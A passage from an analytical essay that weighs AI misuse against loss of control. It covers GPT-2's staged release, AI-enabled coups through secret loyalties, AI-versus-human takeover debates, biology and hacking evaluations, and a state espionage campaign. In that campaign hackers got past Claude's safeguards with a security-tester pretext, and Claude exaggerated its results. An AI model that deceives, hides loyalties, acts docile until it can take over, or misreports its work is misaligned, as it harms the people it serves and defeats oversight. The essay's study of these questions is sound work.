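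This comparison is generous to the report because it picks the best match for each scenario, and a broad scenario is easy to match, but it does show a pattern. The political scenarios came true first, largely because governments already had the data and the police. The digital ones took longer and needed language models much better than anything available in 2018. In the physical domain, cheap drones spread as forecast, but attackers got a long way with human pilots, so AI added less than the scenarios suggested. The people who did use AI were often working for states, although much of the framework is about how AI would help attackers with little skill or money.

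In late 2017, while *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was being written, people on Reddit began using face-swapping software to put real people into pornographic videos, a very common misuse of AI. The report discussed these "deepfakes" under political security, as an early sign that people would soon be unable to trust video evidence, and praised websites for cracking down on them. Oddly, it did not discuss the harm to the people whose faces appeared in the videos, who were the first large group of victims.

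*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also forecast that developers and regulators would see more clearly that the technology was dual-use, and would place more limits on access to powerful systems. That began to happen within a year, at a company where three of the report's authors worked.

### The staged release of GPT-2

One research question in the 2018 report was whether developers should assess the risks of some results before publishing them, which Brundage and colleagues called pre-publication risk assessment. A developer would work out what might happen if a capability became widely available, and then decide how much to publish. They pointed out that openness comes in degrees. Rebuilding a system from a vague description takes a lot of skill, while using a trained model that comes with a tutorial takes very little, so a developer can make misuse harder by publishing less.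 Their example of something perhaps too risky to publish in full was software that imitates a particular person's voice.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also listed reasons to be cautious about reducing openness. Doing so slows research and hampers legitimate uses. The report warned developers not to use misuse as an excuse for secrecy that really serves their competitive interests. It also asked whether anyone could predict with much confidence which capabilities were prone to abuse.

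The idea got its first prominent test on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. On familiar subjects it could write reasonable passages about half the time, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would withhold the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", including fake news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. The company published only a version with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns.

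Amodei, Clark and Brundage, three of the seven people who wrote the announcement, had also worked on the malicious-use report. Brundage had by then moved to OpenAI. Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, who had worked on the report too, commented on drafts of the announcement. Sutskever, who also co-wrote the announcement, had justified secrecy in his 2016 email by the danger that somebody might build an unsafe AI. This time the stated reason was misuse of a system that was nowhere near escaping anyone's control.

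OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss what such systems would mean. In May the company adopted a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each, while sharing the largest with selected partners in AI and security. It released a larger version that month, another in August and the full model in November.

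Many machine-learning researchers were annoyed by the announcement, and the technology site Packt Hub collected some of their reactions from Twitter. Anima Anandkumar told OpenAI, "What you are doing is opposite of open", and accused it of spreading fear, obstructing science and exaggerating the novelty of its work. Mark Riedl called the announcement a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, which he said had done good work, made it look more impressive by withholding it, and got to talk about saving the world. What Riedl described is close to the abuse that the 2018 report had warned against, in which a company makes a claim about safety that also suits its own interests.

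The charge of exaggeration was not entirely fair. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* pointed to a test in which a program must predict a word from a long passage. The score measures how far its predictions are from the right answer, so lower is better. By OpenAI's account, humans score between 1 and 2 and the best earlier program had scored 99. GPT-2 scored 8.6. That is good evidence of a real advance, but it doesn't show that the advance would help a criminal.

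*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on fast.ai, made a more careful case for publishing. It quoted the 2018 recommendations and agreed that judging malicious uses takes a team with varied expertise and deep knowledge of related fields. Its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model, but argued for release because that side had received little thoughtful input so far.

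People who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes them as grateful for an attempt to develop norms, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. It also describes how Conor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI, but decided to keep it private after talking to OpenAI and others. Other researchers also replicated the work in whole or in part. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers argued that the replications had made it pointless for OpenAI to withhold its code.

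By August 2019 OpenAI had looked for malicious use and found none, though it had found several good uses, such as helping people with grammar and completing computer code. But a lack of detected misuse is hard to interpret. The danger may have been small, the delay may have worked, or misuse may have gone unnoticed, since spammers don't have to disclose that a program wrote their messages. Peter Eckersley, another author of the malicious-use report, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had been "a useful experiment".

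GPT-2's staged release tested the procedure better than it tested the danger of misuse. Half of the model's output was poor even on familiar subjects, so a propagandist would still have needed someone to read it all and pick out the usable parts. That gave him little advantage over writing the propaganda himself. But the release did show that one company could slow the spread of a model only until others built their own. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* nevertheless predicted that staged release and model sharing among partners would be a "key foundation" of responsible publication, because the problems would grow with the models.

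To repair the procedure, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access, so that outside testers could publish unflattering results without fear of losing it. Staged release also works only if the developer can prevent the withheld model from leaking. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered through its own servers in 2022, before releasing the model itself. Somebody leaked the model 12 days later, though serious research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

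## Does losing control of an AI make its user's intentions irrelevant?

Anyone with the leaked copy of Stable Diffusion could use it for their own purposes, but the control-first writers thought nobody would be able to use a superintelligence. In the Slate Star Codex essay on OpenAI, Alexander admitted that people can use the AI in a chess computer, but said nobody is very scared of chess computers. He was asking about "AIs powerful enough to be scary".

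This view fails for any AI that is both usable and dangerous, because it assumes that an AI weak enough for people to use is too weak to be dangerous. If that were true of every system, misuse would hardly matter, and control would obviously be the right problem to work on first.

### When nobody can steer

If nobody can steer a superintelligence, its builder's intentions don't affect the result. That reasoning is valid, and MIRI has since strengthened the premise that nobody can steer one.

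MIRI's position statement, *The Problem*, divides the control problem into outer alignment, which means picking the right goal for an AI, and inner alignment, which means getting any particular goal into it. In Yudkowsky's example, the al-Qaeda programmers whose AI fills the solar system with Qur'ans achieved inner alignment but not outer alignment. MIRI thinks today's developers could not achieve even inner alignment, and are extremely far from being able to "make wishes" with a superintelligence.

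Developers train an AI by rewarding its visible behavior, which doesn't determine what goals it will pursue. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants. People ended up with a liking for sweet and fatty food, which served that purpose well until junk food became available. If MIRI is right, a superintelligence built by al-Qaeda would probably fill the solar system with something unrelated to Islam.

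Even then, the builder's character matters until the machine is turned on. Ethics Unwrapped's *If Someone Builds It, Will We All Die?* quotes the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, that everyone will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. A company that believed this and wanted people to live would not build one, but a company that didn't care might.

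The argument also doesn't justify waiting to prepare for misuse until somebody has learned to control a superintelligence, even though people can't use one before then. Suppose it takes ten years to solve control and fifteen years to write and enforce laws against seizing power with AI. If people start on the laws only when control is solved, the laws will be fifteen years late.

### When somebody can

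The control-first argument doesn't apply to the many AI systems that already do roughly what their users ask. Whether those systems are dangerous is a question of fact that arguments about superintelligence can't settle.

Control can also be partial. In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky imagined a man called Fred who owns a genie. The genie explains why Fred's wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway when he tells it to follow orders. Yudkowsky thought giving Fred such a genie would be little better than shooting him. The genie would also endanger Fred's neighbours if he disliked them.

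Partial control of an AI may serve a destructive goal better than a kind one. Making people happy takes a lot of interpretation, which a literal-minded machine is likely to get wrong. Someone who wants to destroy a city won't mind much how the machine fills in the details. Yudkowsky listed four ways to wipe out the human species and called this an easier problem than building a Friendly AI, though he was thinking of careless builders.

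Control can be temporary too. MIRI warns that an AI may act docile when that is convenient without being docile. If an AI obeys for six months and then stops, its owner could overthrow a government in the fifth month. The owner's intentions would matter a great deal to that country, even if the AI later got rid of the owner too.

If engineers solve the control problem completely, the main premise of the control-first argument no longer holds. Unless they build an AI that obeys nobody, as Yudkowsky originally hoped to, they will have built a tool that works for whoever owns it.

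### A model with invented numbers

A small model shows how these cases fit together. The numbers are illustrations, not anyone's estimates.

- w is the chance of a catastrophe from weaker systems, before superintelligence.
- a is the chance that somebody can control the first superintelligence.
- m is the chance that people use it catastrophically if they can control it.

Humanity gets past the weaker systems with probability 1 − w. After that, control fails with probability 1 − a, which the model treats as certain catastrophe. If control succeeds, there is still a chance m of catastrophic use. Therefore:

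total risk = w + (1 − w)[(1 − a) + am]

Suppose w is 0.02 and m is 0.2. The table compares a world where control is unlikely with one where it is likely.

| | a = 0.1 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from weaker systems | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Nobody controls the superintelligence | 88.2% | 9.8% |
| Somebody controls it and uses it catastrophically | 2.0% | 17.6% |
| **Total risk** | **92.2%** | **29.4%** |
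| Fall in total risk if a rises by one percentage point | 0.78 points | 0.78 points |
| Fall in total risk if m drops by one percentage point | 0.10 points | 0.88 points |
| Fall in total risk if w drops by one percentage point | 0.08 points | 0.72 points |

Raising a by one point replaces a certain catastrophe with one of probability m, but only if humanity gets that far, so it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by (1 − w)(1 − m) points. Lowering m by one point helps only if humanity gets that far and somebody controls the AI, so it raises that chance by (1 − w)a points. The two gains are equal when a = 1 − m, which is 0.8 here.

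When control is unlikely, raising the chance of control by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising the chance of preventing misuse by one point, so on these numbers the writers who put control first are right. MIRI's current view is close to this case. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments don't respond aggressively and soon.

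When control is likely, preventing misuse is worth slightly more. Progress on control has cut the total risk by more than two thirds, but it has also made a catastrophic misuse of superintelligence nine times as likely, because people can misuse a superintelligence only if they can control it.

Many people are unsure how likely control is. Suppose someone thinks a is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.95, a range about as wide as the disagreement in the survey Karnofsky cited. Total risk is linear in a, so only the average, 0.5, matters. A point of control is then worth 0.78 and a point of misuse prevention 0.49. That person should value control more, but has no good reason to ignore misuse.

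### Costs, time and smaller harms

The model gives the value of each point but not its cost. At a = 0.1, preventing misuse is still the better use of money if a point of misuse prevention costs less than an eighth as much as a point of control. Nobody knows how many points of control MIRI's seven research fellows could have added in 2016. It may have been none, if partial solutions to the control problem are worthless.

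The difficulty of gaining more control also matters when control is almost assured. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a LessWrong post, describes a safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. People told him to keep working for the sake of the remaining 1 per cent. The post grants that 1 per cent of something huge is still huge, but argues that people should notice when their top priority has become a hundred times less important. In the model, a percentage point of control is worth as much at a = 0.99 as at a = 0.1, but only one point is left to gain, and it may be the hardest to get.

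A slower approach to superintelligence makes w larger. If weaker systems have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each year, w is 0.1 per cent after one year, about 2 per cent after twenty and about 4 per cent after forty.

It may also make control easier. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, a critic of MIRI asked whether three years of work on nearly human-level AI, before it became obviously superintelligent, would change the conclusion. The critic thought those years would make the question much harder to analyse, but would make an AI takeover look about three times less likely. If that cut the chance of losing control from 90 to 30 per cent, *a* would be 0.7. A point of control would then be worth 0.78 and a point of misuse prevention 0.69, so there would be little reason to rank one far above the other.

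The model also leaves out any harm that isn't a catastrophe. If a fraudster takes a pensioner's savings, or a government uses AI to find and imprison a dissident, the victim has suffered whether or not a superintelligence kills everyone twenty years later. In the model, even an epidemic that killed ten million people would not count if humanity recovered.

This distorts the bottom row of the table most. At a = 0.1, reducing w by a point is worth only 0.08, because most of the people it saves would die in the later catastrophe. But those people would have had twenty more years of life, about as much as many medical treatments offer, and doctors provide those treatments even though the patients will eventually die of something else.

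### How bad is losing control?

The model also treats all catastrophes, whether from misuse or loss of control, as equally bad, and it assumes that an uncontrolled superintelligence would win. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book said they had not conclusively settled whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, how hard alignment is, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The model has variables for only the last two, with a for the difficulty of alignment and w for the time before superhuman AI.

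Let r be how bad losing control is, on average, compared with a catastrophic misuse, so that r is 2 if losing control would be twice as bad. It is less than 1 if an uncontrolled AI would often fail, or if being ruled by one would be better than being ruled by a human tyrant. A point of control is now worth (1 − w)(r − m), which equals the value of a point of misuse prevention when a = r − m.

With m still at 0.2, there are very different answers for different values of r.

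- If r is 2, the two are equal only at a = 1.8. No probability can be that high, so a point of control is always worth more.
- If r is 0.5, they are equal at a = 0.3. Preventing misuse is worth more whenever control has a better than 30 per cent chance.
- If r is less than 0.2, improving control makes the expected outcome worse, because it puts the machine in the hands of people who are on average more harmful than the machine.

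Alexander's joke about crying tears of joy assumed that r was very large.

### Coups without followers

How likely people are to misuse a superintelligence depends partly on whether somebody could use it to seize power. Alexander was fairly unconcerned about this in 2015. He trusted the government to stop a rival in time, and he noted that the United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons and, apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, mostly did not press its advantage.

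But an American president in 1946 could not have conquered the world by himself. He would have needed generals, pilots, factory workers and civil servants, and many of them would have refused. Would-be dictators have always had this problem, which is one reason coups fail.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argued that advanced AI could remove the problem. They described three ways a small group, or even one person, might seize power in an established democracy.

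A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. He would then no longer have to persuade soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, or officials who might leak a plan or resign.

The people who run an AI project could also give its systems secret loyalties. For example, an army might buy robots that pass every security test, unaware that the developer still controls them and can make them take part in a coup.

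Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else at designing weapons, planning, persuading people or breaking into computers. They could use it to gain power gradually until they were strong enough to stage a coup.

Alexander relied on the government as a safeguard, but here some of the most likely plotters are in the government. His essay was also about an outsider who suddenly gets a superintelligence, whereas a leader who replaces his army with obedient machines needs only AI that can do soldiers' jobs. That might be possible well before anyone builds a superintelligence, so even if nobody can steer a superintelligence, that would not stop him.

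To prevent coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI projects to set and enforce rules against using their systems for one, check those systems for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most capable ones among several parties. They also want governments to buy the AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Little of this would help if nobody could control the AI. But these measures would take a long time to arrange, so it would be a mistake to wait until somebody can control the AI before starting on them.

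A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* used the same scenario to argue that control still matters. A plotter has to trust his AI to seize power for him and can't easily use people to keep it in check, so the commenter thought a human takeover attempt would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The commenter added that if an AI did conquer a country and hand it to the person who gave the order, that would be a sign that alignment was working.

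This is a good reason to doubt the model's assumption that a and m are independent. A person willing to seize power is probably also willing to take risks with control, so the more such people there are, the lower a becomes. But the commenter's point applies only to misaligned AI and doesn't cover a dictator whose AI is loyal.

### Human rulers and AI rulers

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought had already questioned the usual ranking of these outcomes. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), which he called a rough research note, he leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. In terms of the model, he thought r might be less than 1.

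Davidson began by comparing how humans and AIs acquire their values. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. Developers train today's AI systems on people's judgements of their answers, which rewards the systems for appearing kind and helpful. Developers can also watch an AI much more closely than a society can watch its members. So he expected an AI to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

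The fair comparison is between an AI that has seized power and a human who has, because a person picked at random doesn't take over the world. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that the AI's training had gone wrong. Davidson thought the failure might be mainly in the AI's willingness to accept human control, and that its other values might still be fairly good. It might want roughly what people want but not be reluctant to seize power to get it.

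A human who takes over, on the other hand, is likely to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless. He might also be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson thought less likely of an AI. But Davidson acknowledged that rulers often treat people badly to stay in power. Someone with complete security and limitless wealth would have less reason to, and might behave better.

He also gave a serious argument against his own view. Future AI systems will probably get most of their training from automatically scored tasks, such as writing software. These tasks would reward an AI for making steady progress and using resources well, but not for kindness. If such an AI took over, it might fill the future with something almost worthless to people.

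### Extinction and the hard cases

In the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one LessWrong reader argued that Davidson had missed the most important difference, which is that an AI takeover is much more likely to kill everyone. Hardly any competent human wants humanity to become extinct, but an AI that doesn't follow its makers' intentions could have almost any goal, and pursuing many of those goals would cause extinction as a side effect. The reader added that AI systems routinely learn goals their trainers didn't intend, as when a system trained to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead.

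Another commenter replied that nobody has ever had enough power to show what a human would do with it. Hitler protected his inner circle, but he also needed its help. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with machines he preferred, he might have killed more than 95 per cent of people, and the survivors would have had almost no power.

The first commenter answered that people nearly always want something from other people, even if only to see them cower, so a tyrant would keep some of them alive. As long as there are survivors, things might improve some day, whereas extinction is permanent. The other commenter thought a dictator might come to find AIs better company than humans.

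Nobody can test the psychological claims in this last disagreement, but the point about permanence doesn't depend on them. Even if a human tyrant is as cruel as the worst in history, r is more than 1 if his victims' descendants have a reasonable chance of a good life and an uncontrolled AI would leave no descendants. But r can still be less than 1 if the tyrant makes suffering permanent, as Karnofsky also acknowledged.

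Two other replies are more useful for deciding what to work on. One commenter said that someone choosing whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where alignment barely fails with worlds where it barely succeeds, rather than the average AI takeover with the average human one, because their work makes a difference only where success is in doubt. If alignment barely fails, the AI is more likely to have kept some human values, which lowers r in the cases their work can affect.

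Another commenter thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, because difficulty in aligning an AI makes it more likely to take over and makes its values worse if it does. This commenter expected alignment to become harder as companies did more training based on results.

If that is right, the two sides should disagree even more than the original model suggests. Someone who thinks alignment is hard should expect a low value of a and a high value of r, each of which favours control, while someone who thinks it is easy should expect the opposite, which favours preventing misuse. Each side's view of who would make a worse ruler largely follows from how hard it thinks alignment is, a question nobody has settled.

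The LessWrong discussion also gives a little evidence about how carefully people in AI safety had considered human takeover. The commenter who proposed the question about the average world called it "generally a blind spot" for the forum's users and was embarrassed by how little thought they had given it. This commenter wasn't confident that even the US government would use control of the world well. Another commenter disagreed and recalled that human takeover was a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering, and that several people had concluded it was probably better in expectation. Both may be right, since most of the forum's users wouldn't have seen a private discussion.

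### Obedient AIs and unwanted results

Another route to disaster that isn't in the model requires neither a takeover nor a loss of control over any particular machine. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that small, steady improvements in AI could undermine human influence over the economy, culture and governments. People have some influence over these systems partly because the systems depend on human work and thought. As AI replaces both, voting and consumer choice may have less influence.

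David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that this could happen even if developers learned to align AI with particular people or groups. Society as a whole might still head towards outcomes that nobody wants, such as growth for its own sake.

Duvenaud's argument implies that a user's intentions may make little difference even if he can control his AI. For example, a factory owner with perfectly obedient AI might want to keep employing people, but lose his business to a competitor that had replaced all its workers with AI.

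## Did AI become dangerous in human hands before superintelligence?

Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so any harm people have already done with AI came before superintelligence. Whether the early ranking was right depends on how serious that harm has been and how much of it people could have done without AI.

Three kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse bear on this question. A model breaking into a test network is evidence of capability. A criminal asking it to break into a bank is evidence of attempted misuse, whether or not the attempt works. If the bank's customers lose money, that is realised harm, though the thief may not have needed the model's help. Nearly all the evidence in biology is about capability, while in hacking there is now plenty of evidence of all three kinds.

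### The first tests in biology

Many people feared that a chatbot would help someone without training make a pathogen. RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI published tests of this in January 2024. They gave people written planning tasks and compared those who had a language model with those who had only the internet. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, early controlled studies found limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to what people could already do with internet access.

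These results are now mainly of historical interest. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems. But nobody knew whether beginners could turn such answers into working experiments.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest public test of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

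The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the newest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models, but none in laboratory technique. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

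The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language-model group had slightly higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8 per cent of people with language models succeeded, about six days sooner, against 55.3 per cent of those without. The language-model group also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

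Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that language models made beginners about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

The trial was too small for success rates as low as the ones it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 19 per cent without language models and 40 per cent with them, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that gap. With the real rates, they calculated that they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If ten people with language models had finished instead of four, that would have been twice as many as in the other group, but the same statistical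 test would have given a P value of about 0.15. Researchers usually want one below 0.05, so the trial would still have reported no significant difference.

The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make beginners five or ten times more capable at lab work, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. It is also weak evidence about newer models, because participants mostly used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks.

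### Hands or advice

One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing and watching. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any language model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with language models lost some confidence in them, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

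Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. With colleagues from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at how participants chose pieces of DNA for a later experiment, a step that needs no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who asked for materials as having chosen correctly. But many had asked for several pieces, some of them wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

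That is a success rate of 41 per cent among those who started correctly, so much of the failure happened before practical skill mattered. The figure may overstate how well the others would have done with a correct start, since people who chose correctly may have been more careful in general, and Rodriguez and colleagues accepted that the others might have failed at the bench anyway. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. That suggests a repeat of the trial would find more uplift, but it does not show that beginners would succeed with the improved answers.

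The gap between digital and physical work is large. In a study described in the 2026 review, beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity.

People who work on biosecurity disagree about how much protection the physical work gives. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio (2026), argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. By contrast, in *AI让生物武器更易研发*, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's account of an Australian broadcast, Brendan Walker-Munro, a security researcher at Southern Cross University in Australia, said that having the method is still different from being able to carry it out. Experts in that account pointed to equipment and materials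 costing tens of thousands of dollars.

Hong and colleagues' trial provides some evidence for each side. More than half of the beginners learned to grow cells without AI, a task the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But very few in either group completed all three central tasks, even though they were given a laboratory and materials.

### Why uplift is hard to measure

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR's account, written by one of the trial's co-authors. Companies released four new frontier models while it ran. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so it can't run a trial like this for each one. The co-author proposed a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quicker tests are reliable.

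Developers do run smaller trials. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection describes asking beginners to write a plan for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon. Some used an early version of Reflection's Beam model, and others used Kimi K3, an existing model. Reflection judged the plans against 14 features that a working protocol should have. It acknowledged that the results were not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It said it was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

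The choice of comparison matters as much as the size of the trial. Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would make the world more dangerous, so it made sense to compare Beam with a model that people could already use. But if every developer does this, the total risk can grow without anyone measuring it. Suppose each new generation of models makes a beginner 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the one before. A small trial would probably miss each increase, but after four generations beginners would be nearly three times as likely to succeed as at the start.

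The choice of participants also matters. Beginners are easy to recruit, but the review suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. The METR account warns that trials of expert teams working on new weapons would be much harder to run, since experts are scarce and there is no agreed measure of success for research that hasn't been done before.

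Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, explained in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is one small step. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Nobody can ethically test the whole process, so researchers test parts of it and have to guess how the parts combine. A trial can also underestimate the danger if its participants use AI less skilfully than a determined attacker would after months of practice. In the 2025 trial, 40 per cent of those with language models never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what had gone wrong.

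### What biologists asked Claude to do

Most evidence of what people try to do with AI in biology comes from the companies that run the models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons.

In one case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system, and the researchers would have done the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of biologists in regions where the company does not offer its models. When Claude refused a request, the platform could pass it to a competitor's model. In another case, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on how a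 type of virus might evade immunity.

Anthropic wrote that the people in these cases are working scientists and that it does "not assert that they intended harm". Misuse requires intent, so some or all of these cases may not be misuse. Research that makes a virus more dangerous can also help to make a vaccine, and the scientists may believe they are helping to make one. Anthropic pointed out that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of people who didn't know its purpose.

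Anthropic said that tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, had clearly shown that they were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It said it could no longer be certain of this for its newest models and had put stricter limits on them. Anthropic has not shown that the newest models are dangerous, but its tests no longer rule it out.

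Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and organisms, for understandable reasons, and it has a commercial interest in making its models look powerful. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the company keeps making claims nobody can verify and that the media repeat them without question. That is one person's reaction, but they are right about verification. The admission about the 2025 models is easier to believe because it is less dramatic and agrees with Hong and colleagues' independent trial.

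Company safeguards also don't prevent the misuse of models that people can download. RAND tested several of these open-weight models and found their abilities "quite comparable" to those of the leading closed ones. Removing their safeguards was easy and cheap, so many capable people could do it.

None of these studies and reports describes a biological attack carried out with help from AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* adds that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a weapons project or releasing a pathogen by itself.

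### Tests of hacking ability

Hacking is easier to study because the whole attack takes place on computers and researchers can build a network for a model to attack. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the first two years of that work.

AISI tests models on short tasks that involve finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks. A year later, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

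To measure the trend, AISI defines each task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates the length of task that a model can complete four times out of five, with a fixed limit on how much text the model may process. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The change raised the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a one-off jump. AISI's set of tasks had become too easy to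 measure the best models, since only six would take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

A real attack takes many steps, so AISI also built simulated networks. "The Last Ones" is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, and "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. The table gives the results AISI reported in spring 2026, some of them taken from news coverage of its work in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

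| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average | Never completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 attempts, 3 of 10 in a later report | Not completed in the first report |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times might have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and one that succeeds six times might have a rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. The rise from three to six successes could therefore be partly luck. The success at "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, is better evidence of progress.

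The main objection is that these networks had no defenders watching for intruders, and that AISI gave the models a foothold inside the network and explicit instructions. AISI said its results don't show how the models would do against defended systems in the real world, and that it was adding active defences to its tests. But many real networks are badly defended, and AISI also said that models would probably do better if they were allowed to process more text.

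### Spies and thieves

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered a spying campaign that it linked to the Chinese state. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The hackers built a system that gave Claude the technical work in small pieces. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of this work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

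The hackers controlled Claude only imperfectly. Anthropic had trained it to avoid harmful behaviour, so they told it that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check everything. They still controlled it well enough to break into several organisations. The control-first argument left out the possibility that people could use an AI to steal even if it was too unreliable for anyone to trust with the world.

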